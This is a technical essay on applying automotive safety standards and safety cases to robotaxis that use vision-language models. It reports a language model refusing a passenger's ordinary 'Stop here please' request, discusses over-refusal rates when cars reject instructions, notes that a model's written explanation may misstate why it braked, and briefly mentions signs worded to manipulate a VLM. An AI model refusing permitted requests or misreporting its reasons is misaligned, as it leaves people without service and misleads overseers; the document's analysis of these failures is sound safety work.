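When a test driver encounters an Area 3 scenario, the scenario moves to Area 2 because the engineers now know about it. If they then modify the system successfully, the scenario moves to Area 1. Nobody can count the scenarios left in Area 3, so the argument for release has to rest on a statistical estimate of how often the vehicle will encounter one.

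The four areas divide scenarios differently from the ODD, and scenarios from all four can occur inside it. The burst main scene satisfies every condition in the taxi's ODD entry, but it belongs to Area 3 or Area 4 until somebody thinks of it or encounters it.

### The causal chain at the burst water main

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency and so starts the hazardous behaviour. If the insufficiency is in one component, the immediate result is an output insufficiency, meaning that the component's output is wrong or inadequate. This may or may not affect how the vehicle behaves. Harm also requires that someone is in a position to be hurt and that nobody can prevent it in time.

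Suppose this time that the man is raising his palm to the taxi and beckoning to a van coming the other way. The table compares this case with a classic one, in which low sun blinds a camera.

| Link | Low sun | Burst water main |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The sun is just above the horizon, straight ahead, and the road is wet | Two gestures at once, each for a different driver |
| Functional insufficiency | The camera saturates and the detector needs contrast | The VLM does not reliably determine whom a gesture addresses |
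| Component's output | No box around a pedestrian | "Proceed" |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake | The taxi drives past the man into the closed section |
| Circumstances | The pedestrian is crossing and does not notice the car | A worker steps out from behind a parked digger |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian | The taxi hits the worker |

Engineers could break the chain at the burst main in several places. If the planner uses lidar to detect the worker and brakes in time, the VLM's error does not cause a collision. ISO calls a weakness a "multiple-point functional insufficiency" if it leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses in other components. Engineers will find it much harder to tell which component was at fault if the VLM passes vectors instead of words to the planner.

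The specification may also have a gap for the same scene. If nobody has specified whether the board or the man takes priority, a VLM that reads both correctly could still contribute to a hazard.

In the low-sun case, engineers can work with physical quantities at almost every link. They can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and direction of travel. They can drive the same street at the same hour with a dummy pedestrian, plot the detection rate against the sun's height and choose a minimum height. They can then add radar, or have the car slow down or avoid that street while the sun is below that height.

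The burst-main case has no such quantity. The VLM may give the same answer if the man moves two metres but a different one if he turns his wrist.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, but leaves hazard analysis to those standards because hazards are defined at the vehicle level. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the new specification covers the AI model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 continues to cover the complete function and its conventional parts.

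The specification adds a life cycle for AI components and a method for deriving their safety requirements, including a more precise definition of the inputs they must handle. A long clause covers datasets, from their requirements to their maintenance. Other clauses cover testing, safety analysis, the argument that the component is safe enough, and measures after release.

ISO 21448 provides a model of how errors arise. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the testing company UL, gives an example. A detector's training data contains no images of a certain animal because the specification was incomplete. When the animal appears on the road, which is the triggering condition, the detector misses it. The developer can trace the error past the detector to a decision about data and correct that decision.

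The method depends on the component already having a requirement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for each component, and argues that this assumption is false for Level 3 systems. The taxi's engineers have the same difficulty when they try to derive a permitted error rate for gestures from a collision rate.

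ISO/PAS 8800 applies to a VLM on board a vehicle because its scope is not restricted to particular AI methods. ISO describes it as covering the principles of "established and well-understood classes of ML" without focusing on the details of any specific method. Its clause on deriving requirements works through the case of supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples, as with a detector. ISO's August 2024 draft includes annex headings on four topics relevant to a VLM: transfer learning (adapting a trained model to a new task), modifying models, teacher-student training and "alignment of intention". But no clause or annex heading is about a general model that another company has pretrained on web data.

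Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, found only a few short passages in the specification on whether an AI system's behaviour matches human values and intent. The specification suggests methods including adversarial testing, reward modelling and value specification. Feakins and colleagues interpret value specification as written instructions to the model, and note that nobody has shown that such instructions work in a safety-critical setting.

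ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and a second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July.

### Specifying the right answer

*Scenario-based safety assessment of AI-enhanced automated driving systems*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes ISO 21448 as insufficient for data-driven AI. This criticism combines several difficulties that are better judged separately. One is that engineers can hardly specify correct behaviour for every situation, especially the unusual scenes that a VLM is meant to interpret.

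An experiment by Feakins and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover shows how this affects testing. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's spoken request, sends it to a language model and turns the model's answer into a vehicle command. They gave four models the same 30 requests and compared their answers with those of a simple keyword rule. The models agreed with the rule in 57 to 70 per cent of cases.

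Feakins and colleagues caution that those figures are not success rates, because the rule is sometimes questionable. For "Please speed up" on a highway, the rule and all four models selected a lane change to the left. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rule and three models selected a lane change to the right, while GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed. The program's specification does not determine which response is safer.

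ISO 21448 largely allows for this problem. It counts an incomplete specification as a functional insufficiency, whether or not anyone has noticed the gap, and gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified that sign. The standard also defines the intended functionality at vehicle level. Engineers can therefore require the taxi to stay out of a closed section unless an authorised person directs it to enter, without describing how the VLM should interpret hand signals. The requirement would be the same if a remote assistant interpreted the scene.

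This answers most of the objection for the flagger, since people can usually find out afterwards what he meant. The board is harder because reasonable drivers could disagree about whether a taxi carrying a resident may go straight on. The manufacturer can still specify a cautious response, such as waiting for a remote assistant, and accept the delay.

### Triggers made of words and gestures

ISO's definition of a triggering condition is broad enough to include a sentence written on a board. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The difficulty is finding such triggers before they cause an accident.

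Software can search for physical triggers systematically. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), software builds scenes in a simulator from a description of where things are. A scene counts as a triggering condition if, at any time during the run, the system violates a safety constraint, written g(AS) < 0. Occlusion, clutter and narrow passages suit this method because a program can move a wall by half a metre and run the scene again.

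The meaning of a scene can't be measured on a scale as weather can. Adding "no" to "residents straight on" reverses the instruction but changes only a small part of the image, while repainting the whole board changes far more of the image without altering the instruction. TNO uses the term "semantic gap" for the missing connection between the concepts in which people write requirements and the pixels a camera records. Testers can instead vary meaning by category. For road works, the categories could include negations, exceptions for certain drivers, conflicts between a sign and a person, doubtful authority, and several people gesturing at once. Each category yields scenarios that engineers can test and add to Area 2 or Area 1. There is no proof that the list of categories is complete, so the standard relies on its search for unknown scenarios to find any gaps. This search works less well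 for meaning than for weather, because a test fleet in a rainy city meets rain every week but may drive for months without meeting a handwritten exception for residents. Some researchers therefore want a model to look for such scenes during the drive, as in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026).

Words also blur the boundary between safety and security. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by other road users but excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A misleading sign that a neighbour puts up to keep traffic out of the street probably falls under ISO 21448, but a sign worded specifically to manipulate the taxi's VLM could fall under ISO/SAE 21434, even if the sign and the resulting behaviour are identical. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams has to make sure that one of them analyses such cases.

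### Small changes that flip the answer

When engineers test a known scenario, they usually want the result to apply to similar ones. If the taxi stops for a flagger at 20 metres and at 30 metres, they would like to conclude that it also stops at 25. That conclusion is weaker if a slight change in lighting or wording changes the model's answer. Area 1 would then contain scattered scenarios that passed, with hazardous ones between them. Experiments such as *When and How Severely* (2026) examine how driving models respond to altered inputs.

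This problem is older than VLMs. ISO 21448 lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a cause of hazardous behaviour, and detectors can also lose an object from one frame to the next. Engineers usually respond by generating many small random variations of the scene and measuring how often the taxi does something dangerous, rather than relying on a single passed test. This works even if similar scenes give different results, but the variations must resemble those on real streets.

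Engineers can also have the taxi proceed only after the VLM has given the same answer for several frames. If the VLM were wrong in 1 per cent of frames and the errors were independent, the chance of three wrong answers in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. If the same misunderstanding caused all three errors, the chance would remain close to 1 per cent. Repetition therefore helps against errors caused by flicker in the image, but hardly at all against a phrase that the VLM consistently misreads. Existing SOTIF methods work tolerably well for the flicker errors.

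### Weaknesses inherited from pretraining

A car maker that buys a general model may be unable to examine the origin of the model's weaknesses, but some of them are predictable. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) notes that lidar and radar, which supply three-dimensional geometry and speed, are difficult to add to such models. Engineers who know this can test the model's distance estimates or avoid relying on them.

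Slow responses are equally easy to anticipate. ISO lists limited computing performance among its examples of insufficiencies, and engineers can time a model's responses. In the Talk2Drive experiment, GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds from speech to command, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 26 metres. One run with Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds. These were general models from 2025 or earlier, so the times are weak evidence of how fast a small model optimised for a car would be.

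A language model can also fail in ways that engineers would hardly expect from a braking function. When someone said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the three newer models all selected the stop command. One refusal by an old model is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues attribute the refusal to the model's general training in what to refuse. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also list refusals to process an image as one of three kinds of VLM error on traffic scenes, along with reporting objects that are not there and missing real ones.

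The strongest reply is that the hazard analysis does not depend on the implementation. "The vehicle does not stop when it should" would be a hazard whatever software the car used. The taxi can treat a refusal or a late answer as "cannot tell" and slow down, even if no one knows why the model refused. ISO 21448 also covers development shared among several companies and components that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind.

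But that reply explains how to respond to a weakness better than how to diagnose it. In UL's example, the developer could find the missing animal, collect images of it and retrain the detector. A car maker without access to the pretraining data can trace the hazard only as far as "the model misreads this gesture". It can fine-tune the model on more gestures, but Feakins and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data had unintended effects. A remedy outside the model, such as a second sensor or a restriction on use, is often safer. How serious this problem is depends on the supplier. Waymo and the developers of Gemini belong to the same parent company, so Waymo may be able to learn more about its model's training than a manufacturer that licenses one.

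### Updates that reopen the analysis

Under ISO 21448, engineers return to the specification after a functional modification. New weights for the VLM can change how the taxi behaves even if nobody has edited a requirement. A scenario known to be non-hazardous before the update (Area 1) may now be hazardous without anyone knowing it (Area 3).

Conventional software also changes, but engineers can often show which modules an edit affects and concentrate their tests there. Retraining can alter weights throughout a network, so if the developer improves the VLM's reading of Spanish signs, nobody can confirm by inspecting the new weights that its reading of gestures at night is unchanged.

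Much of the earlier work still applies. The hazards stay the same because they describe the vehicle, and the acceptance criteria don't change either. The engineers can also run the new model on every recorded scene that the old one faced. But they cannot simply carry over the search for unknown scenarios, since kilometres driven with the old model are weaker evidence about the new one. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the general problem in a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment.

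The work an update causes also depends on the manufacturer's records. ISO 26262 requires engineers to link safety requirements to the hardware and software designs that implement them. According to *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025), ISO 21448 describes such traceability only as "desirable" and sets no specific requirement. A manufacturer that has not recorded which test supports which claim will have to repeat more of the analysis than one that has. It could avoid much of this work by updating the VLM rarely, but the fleet would then keep the model's known errors for longer.

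## UL 4600 and safety cases for models that take instructions

Before releasing a robotaxi, a manufacturer has to explain why its ODD, hazard analysis, test reports and driving records show that the vehicle is safe enough. This explanation is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600 is an American standard for building and judging safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision.

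The idea for UL 4600 came from a meeting in April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University became the standard's lead technical contributor. He said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that it standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

### Claims, argument and evidence

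A claim is a statement about the vehicle that could turn out to be false. Evidence is the data behind it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. For the robotaxi with a VLM adviser, one fragment of the case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the taxi does not enter a closed section of road unless an authorised person directs it to.
- **Sub-claim A:** the taxi notices when a person or a sign is directing traffic.
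- **Sub-claim B:** when the VLM outputs "proceed", the person did mean this taxi to proceed.
- **Sub-claim C:** when the VLM outputs "cannot tell", the taxi waits and contacts a remote assistant.
- **Evidence for B:** the error rate in trials with many different people, gestures and lighting conditions.

This argument has a gap because all of its sub-claims would still be true if the VLM correctly output "stop" and the planner drove on. A reviewer can find the gap by reading the argument, without further testing.

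Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements, which are topics for the safety case to consider. The standard grades these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Manufacturers can skip topics that do not apply to their vehicle. Koopman describes the lists as a way to avoid missing something important.

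*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that UL 4600 defines "safe" as an acceptable level of remaining risk, as set by the safety case, so the manufacturer decides what level is acceptable. In other respects the standard is broader than ISO 26262. It counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses, and it highly recommends adding up the risk of the whole system instead of judging each hazard alone. The system, which UL 4600 calls the "item", includes off-board functions that help control the vehicle, so a VLM that runs on a remote server and advises the planner would fall within the safety case.

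### Who checks the case, and against which edition

The manufacturer first audits its own safety case, and then an independent assessor examines it. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor may be an employee of the manufacturer, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body. The assessment report states how far the case meets the standard but does not disclose the case. A company that conforms receives no special certificate and does not have to announce its conformance.

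Companies can also use UL 4600 without an assessment. UL Standards & Engagement, its non-profit publisher, says that some treat it as guidance, and that Waymo and the truck developer Aurora refer to it in their safety-case documents. Such a reference is much weaker evidence than an assessor's signature. The standard is voluntary, unlike the safety case that UN approval rules require. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a bill in the US Congress would make a safety case compulsory for autonomous trucks in interstate commerce.

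The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), dated 17 March 2023. The American National Standards Institute's web store lists it as the most recent version. Earlier editions appeared in 2020 and 2022, and the publisher had expected to revise the standard about once a year. The current edition predates Wayve's road tests of LINGO-2 and Li Auto's VLM, both from 2024.

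UL (2023) reported that the third edition added examples for trucks and requirements on what a vehicle does after an incident. These requirements proved relevant in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath. A list of topics can cover a problem before it occurs, at least when its writers have thought hard about the physical situation.

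### Indicators that test the argument after launch

A safety case written before launch rests partly on predictions. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims still hold in service. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) credits the standard with attaching these indicators to particular elements of the case, so that a bad result shows which part of the argument has failed.

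Suppose the manufacturer claims that its taxis wrongly enter a closed section at most once in 10,000 encounters with road works. A fleet with 2,000 such encounters a day should record no more than about six wrong entries in 30 days. If it records 15, the claim is almost certainly false, because a fleet that just met the limit would record 15 or more in only about one month in 700. The manufacturer then has to revise the claim or modify the taxis, even if there has been no collision.

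This works only if somebody notices the wrong entries. If a VLM mistakenly took a beckoning hand as meant for the taxi, the record would show an ordinary, successful manoeuvre. The count of wrong entries therefore has to come from other sources, such as the road authority's list of closures, remote assistants or complaints from the site, and each misses some cases.

### Excluding a condition without dropping it

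Manufacturers can simplify a safety case by narrowing the ODD, but UL 4600 limits how much work this saves. Under the scope of the third edition (UL, 2023), a manufacturer that excludes a troublesome condition must argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk.

In one of UL's examples, a manufacturer has excluded snow from the ODD, but unforecast snow can still fall during a trip, so the safety case has to cover it. The manufacturer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow, and provides evidence that such snow is so rare in the deployment area that the added risk from occasional stops is acceptable.

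In the earlier formula for expected harm per hour, the first half of this argument limits h_out, the harm outside the ODD, and the second half limits p, the share of driving time spent outside it. Whether a given car passes could depend on whether it drives in Phoenix or Chicago.

The average rate of stops can mislead because a snow squall reaches every taxi in a district at once. If each of 200 taxis meets unforecast snow once in two years, the average is one stopped taxi every three or four days. In practice, the city would have no such stops for most of the two years, then 200 taxis standing in traffic lanes on one evening. Koopman and Widen describe several mass strandings of robotaxis, including one that the operator attributed to a mobile network overloaded by a concert on other streets. They also cite 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported interference from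 robotaxis. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had harmed a person, but a stationary taxi can delay a fire engine, so an argument that in-lane stops are safe has to account for the people held up behind the taxi.

The difficulty with unmarked roads is knowing where they are. In UL's example, a manufacturer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings and relies on its maps and a geofence to keep the vehicle away from them. It must also argue that it will quickly identify roads that have lost their markings during resurfacing but are still open to traffic, because maps made before the work will not show the change.

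UL also treats disorderly scenes as in scope unless the safety case specifically excludes them. In one example, a crowd is in the street at a fire, among hoses, burning debris and dead traffic signals. Injured people at the exits are calling for autonomous taxis to take them to hospital. In another, a vehicle is the first to park in an open field with cows and hay bales. The manufacturer has to argue that the risk is acceptable if the vehicle ends up in such a place, though the vehicle does not have to provide full service there.

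The maker of the taxi at the burst water main could use this rule to exclude people directing traffic, but it would then have to justify what the taxi does when it meets one anyway. The taxi would no longer have to interpret the gestures of the man in the reflective jacket, which is the harder task. It would still have to notice that he is directing traffic, and it may depend on the VLM for that. Engineers could make detection easier by having the taxi stop for anyone standing in the road near cones, but they would need to argue that the many unnecessary stops are acceptable.

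Koopman and Widen think it is even harder to recognise that a vehicle has exceeded its limits than to stop it safely. They suggest that if few people in the training data wore yellow, a detector might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker, or even as a person. An exclusion that depends on recognising construction workers would then fail when the taxi encountered one in yellow.

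### Where a general model strains the argument

The prompt elements cannot make a safety case complete, and UL describes its lists as non-exhaustive. Koopman and Widen explain that this matters on public roads because a large share of the risk may come from many hazards that are each very rare. If there are 10,000 kinds of hazard, and a vehicle meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average, it will meet a hazard about every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing will then reveal about 100 hazards, nearly all different, and fixing every one will lower the total rate by only about 1 per cent.

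Koopman and Widen say ISO 21448 presumes that developers can reach an acceptable level of risk before release. UL 4600 allows for more uncertainty at release, so it relies on indicators and corrections from the field. That suits a VLM, because its developers may not be able to list its weaknesses in advance. A general model may also handle more of the rare hazards than a detector, because it has learned from far more varied material. But a manufacturer can include that in a safety case only as a claim to test, because the breadth of the training data does not show which of the 10,000 hazards the model handles.

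Training data causes a second difficulty. UL 4600 explicitly covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes further and treats the data as the specification of a learned component. It recommends that designers state how much data the component needs for each scenario and how that data should vary. A car maker that licenses a VLM can do this only for its own driving examples.

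The car maker can still build an argument because UL 4600 accepts different kinds of support, such as test results and other components that catch the VLM's mistakes. It should collect its own unpublished test scenes, because photographs from a public driving dataset may already be in the supplier's web data, and a good score could then partly reflect memory. The National Academies likewise want a separate verification team to gather its own data.

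Suppliers also change their models. UL requires an argument that a robust mix of analysis, simulation and track and road testing supports each software update as well as the original vehicle. It also expects the company that assembles the system to confirm its suppliers' safety arguments, but the developer of a general model may have no safety argument about driving for that company to confirm. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, an update could invalidate the taxi's safety case without any change to the car. A manufacturer can prevent this with a contract that fixes the model version and lets it test each replacement before it reaches the fleet. The manufacturer must then pay for retesting, even when the supplier considers the change small.

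A VLA's written explanation is another output of the model, and it may not give the actual cause of the vehicle's behavior. For example, a VLA could brake because of the cones and still output "slowing for the worker ahead" along with its path. The sentence alone therefore doesn't establish that the worker caused the braking.

Engineers can check a model's explanation for braking by editing the scene. If the explanation is that the car braked for a road worker, but it brakes just as hard when they remove the worker from the image and leave the cones, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. The National Academies recommend similar tests, altering backgrounds or irrelevant details to see whether a model has learned a shortcut. Their example is an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. A safety case could use explanations that pass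 many such tests, but only for the kinds of scene that the engineers edited.

### The case for a goal-based standard

UL 4600 sets goals, which makes it easier to apply when the technology changes. It does not require lidar or any fixed number of test miles. The claim that a taxi will not drive into a closed section means the same thing whether the taxi uses a detector, a VLM or a remote assistant. A rule about the number of labelled pedestrian images would be of little use for assessing a model trained mostly on web pages. Gatik, which operates autonomous delivery trucks, gives this neutrality about technology as one reason for basing its safety cases on UL 4600.

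UL leaves it to society to decide how much risk is acceptable, so an assessor has no standard error rate for gestures to judge the taxi against. An assessor with little experience of VLMs might also accept a poorly supported argument about one. Koopman and Widen, who have inside knowledge of the standard, warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to interpret its definitions in whatever way costs least.

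UL 4600 borrowed its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which limits the case to "a given application in a given environment". That made sense when a pilot could decide not to fly in a storm. An autonomous vehicle has to enforce its own limits, so Koopman and Widen propose deleting the environment from the definition and requiring acceptable safety wherever the vehicle is. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, was still asking whether the existing definition is broken. The duty attached to exclusions already addresses part of this problem by stopping a manufacturer from ending its argument at the edge of the ODD. Changing the definition would make that requirement harder to overlook.

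Koopman and Widen would also replace a single calculation of risk with a set of constraints that the vehicle must satisfy. They imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, which many people would reject. They also cite a real driver-assistance feature that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph until a recall. They argue that automating a breach of traffic law would probably count as an unreasonable risk even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

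ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving systems, addresses some of what UL 4600 leaves open. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes it as covering design, verification and validation, with risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after launch. UL 4600 concentrates on the structure of the argument and the range of topics it covers. For the taxi, a manufacturer could follow ISO/TS 5083 to plan tests of the VLM alone, of the VLM with the planner and of the complete vehicle, then use UL 4600 to judge whether the results support its claims. ISO/TS 5083 also ties the safety case to specific features and environments, so Koopman and Widen's objection applies to it too.

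### When a passenger can instruct the car

Besides interpreting signs and gestures outside the car, some VLAs accept instructions from passengers. The ODD taxonomies have no branch for what a passenger might say. An engineer could add a "passenger instruction" attribute, but would then have to decide which values to allow.

No list of permitted phrases can settle that. "Turn left" is harmless at an empty junction and dangerous when a cyclist is alongside. If I is the set of possible instructions and OD the space of operating conditions, the safe combinations form a set

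S ⊂ I × OD

and the car should accept instruction i in situation x only if the pair (i, x) belongs to S. Banning some instructions outright removes the few that are dangerous everywhere. For the rest, the car has to judge the words and the road together, and an ODD that lists only road conditions cannot draw the boundary.

UL 4600 is an awkward fit for passengers who give driving instructions. Its scope assumes that the vehicle travels from a defined start to a defined end without human intervention, and its example of human input is an occupant requesting a destination. A passenger who says "overtake that van" is influencing the driving itself. The standard covers foreseeable misuse and risks that occupants create, so the manufacturer has to consider the instruction as a hazard. But it excludes any safety credit for a human who performs or supervises the driving, so the manufacturer cannot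 argue that the passenger would have checked the road before giving the instruction.

Waymo's Gemini cabin assistant does not raise this problem because it cannot control the vehicle's movement. Research VLAs connect instructions more directly to the vehicle's path.

### RAISE and the safety case for SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, by Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), is the most direct attempt to write a safety case for a driving model that takes instructions. They apply their method, RAISE, to SimLingo, a camera-based research vision-language-action (VLA) model from 2025 that drives in the CARLA driving simulator. One of their concerns is a car that obeys an instruction to reverse without checking what is behind it.

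RAISE begins with the hazard analysis and risk assessment familiar from ISO 26262. Yu and colleagues list five functions for SimLingo, which are to process camera information properly, reach the destination, comment on the driving, align its "action space" and reject dangerous instructions. They then list ways in which each function can fail. They combine the failures with nine operational scenarios:

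- at an intersection
- changing lanes
- making a U-turn
- overtaking
- increasing speed
- holding a constant speed
- slowing down
- stopping
- reversing

Five functions and nine scenarios give 45 pairs to consider, even if each function fails in only one way. The analysts rate each hazardous event for severity, likelihood and controllability, as is usual, and set a safety goal for the hazards with top priority. A passenger with no pedals can do little about a bad manoeuvre, so the controllability rating applies poorly to a car without a driver, as Koopman and Widen note of such vehicles in general.

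Yu and colleagues extend the analysis with "safe events", which record what should happen when the car carries out a safe instruction in each scenario. A conventional hazard analysis excludes such events because it covers only what can go wrong. Safe events receive no risk rating or safety goal.

Yu and colleagues used the results to develop two reusable templates for part of a safety case. The "reject instruction" pattern supports the claim that the system refuses dangerous instructions, and the "accept adequate instructions" pattern supports the claim that it carries out safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by situation, such as a vehicle at an intersection where a dangerous instruction could cause a crash, and contains placeholders that analysts fill in for their own system. To make the patterns more general, Yu and colleagues also drew on the scenarios of another VLA, LMDrive.

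A safety case needs both patterns because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Suppose a fleet receives 10,000 instructions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If the cars refuse 98 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the others, they will obey two dangerous instructions and refuse 495 reasonable ones every day. Making the cars more cautious will reduce the number of dangerous instructions they obey but increase the number of reasonable ones they refuse. Some wrong refusals are themselves hazardous, such as refusing an ill passenger's request to stop.

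Yu and colleagues give a different reason for the second goal. They say SimLingo should accept safe instructions so that it reaches its destination without collecting too many penalty points. These points, which are used to score simulated drives, may correspond to dangers on real roads, but a safety case for driving on them would have to state those dangers directly.

The completed case starts from the claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. In the recorded context, the system runs in CARLA as a closed loop, so its actions affect what it meets next. Other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, and the only sensor named is a camera. The argument branches into goals that include rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. Further goals beneath these cover the operational scenarios.

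The evidence is the weakest part. In the last step of RAISE, the analyst searches the system's existing documents for evidence to support each of the lowest goals. No step calls for a new experiment if the documents contain nothing suitable, although Yu and colleagues say that unsupported goals can reveal remaining safety deficits. They cite good results for VLAs on the CARLA Leaderboard, which runs driving systems along predefined routes in varied traffic and weather. In describing the SimLingo case, they don't report how often the system refused dangerous instructions or wrongly refused safe ones, the two figures most needed to support their new patterns. A high score for completing routes doesn't measure either rate, because a car can finish a route well without ever receiving a dangerous instruction.

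### What a simulator-only case can support

The SimLingo case is useful as a list of what a manufacturer would have to demonstrate. A simulated car can't hurt anyone, so the claim that SimLingo is safe enough to use means little outside CARLA. A company putting a similar system on the road would have to replace much of the recorded context. Real pedestrians watch the car, hesitate, and sometimes step out because they expect it to stop, rather than moving randomly. Real passengers mumble, change their minds and talk to each other, so the car has to work out which remarks are instructions. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work.

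Simulation is nevertheless a good way to collect some of the missing evidence, since testers cannot instruct a real car to reverse towards a real child. To claim an error rate below 1 per cent in each of the nine scenarios, a manufacturer would need 2,691 error-free trials, or the 299 calculated earlier for each scenario. That is feasible in a simulator if testers vary the wording, the speaker and the traffic enough for the trials to count as independent.

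UL 4600 also requires the manufacturer to consider how inaccurate or incomplete simulation models affect the argument. To check the simulated instruction trials, the manufacturer could repeat a sample of them on a closed track, using dummies as pedestrians and recorded speech from real passengers, and compare the refusals with those in CARLA. If the car refused 99 per cent of dangerous instructions in the simulator but 90 per cent on the track, the simulated results could no longer support the claim about the road, however many trials the manufacturer had simulated.

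## What approval rules require of the domain

UL 4600 is voluntary, but two new United Nations instruments require a safety case and a description of the ODD. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on 24 June 2026. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the GTR as the first internationally harmonised framework for fully automated driving.

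### Two instruments for two legal systems

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries recognise the approval. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters developed the two texts in parallel to keep their technical requirements consistent.

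Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it from that date. GTR 26 takes effect in each country only when that country writes it into national law.

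Both instruments cover only systems that perform the whole driving task. The general models that have reached private buyers so far are in Level 2 driver assistance, so neither instrument applies to them, but a robotaxi with a VLM adviser would need to comply.

### The ODD that a manufacturer must describe

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, under the GTR's January 2026 draft, a manufacturer must describe the ODD's geographic limits, its roads (including their type, condition and speed limits), its weather and lighting, and important dynamic elements such as other road users. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the last changes to Regulation 185 before the vote. Most changed numbering and cross-references, but some amended the fallback and data-recording provisions.

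The taxi's maker could fill in these headings from its existing ODD. The resulting description would not include the VLM's component domain, which the maker would have to put in the safety case instead.

The GTR's general performance requirements go beyond the description. Sidley reports that the ADS must detect and respond to relevant objects and events and obey traffic rules, and that its driving "shall not cause a collision". If the taxi drove past the man at the burst water main into the closed section, it could breach these requirements even though its ODD entry does not mention gestures.

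The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, quotes a requirement that after a collision the vehicle should remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance objects that such agents may be far away. Another difficulty is that a driverless car has to distinguish a police officer from a bystander who wants the road cleared. A manufacturer might well use a VLM to make that judgement.

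The overall benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance and Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, usually ask regulators for different things, but both complain that the draft gives no way to measure equivalence with such a driver. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the benchmark. An assessor would have no common error rate to apply to gestures, as under UL 4600.

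### Behaviour at the boundary

According to Consumer Reports, the draft requires safe management of ODD boundaries, with a transition to a minimal risk condition where necessary. The UN term for this condition is "mitigated risk condition". The UN texts also distinguish features that rely on a person to take over (ADSF-1, roughly Level 3) from those that don't (ADSF-2, roughly Level 4). For an ADSF-1 feature, the system must keep checking that this person is awake and correctly seated.

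SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes wording to clarify that driverless features are not held to a lower standard than other features. After an ODD exit, both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

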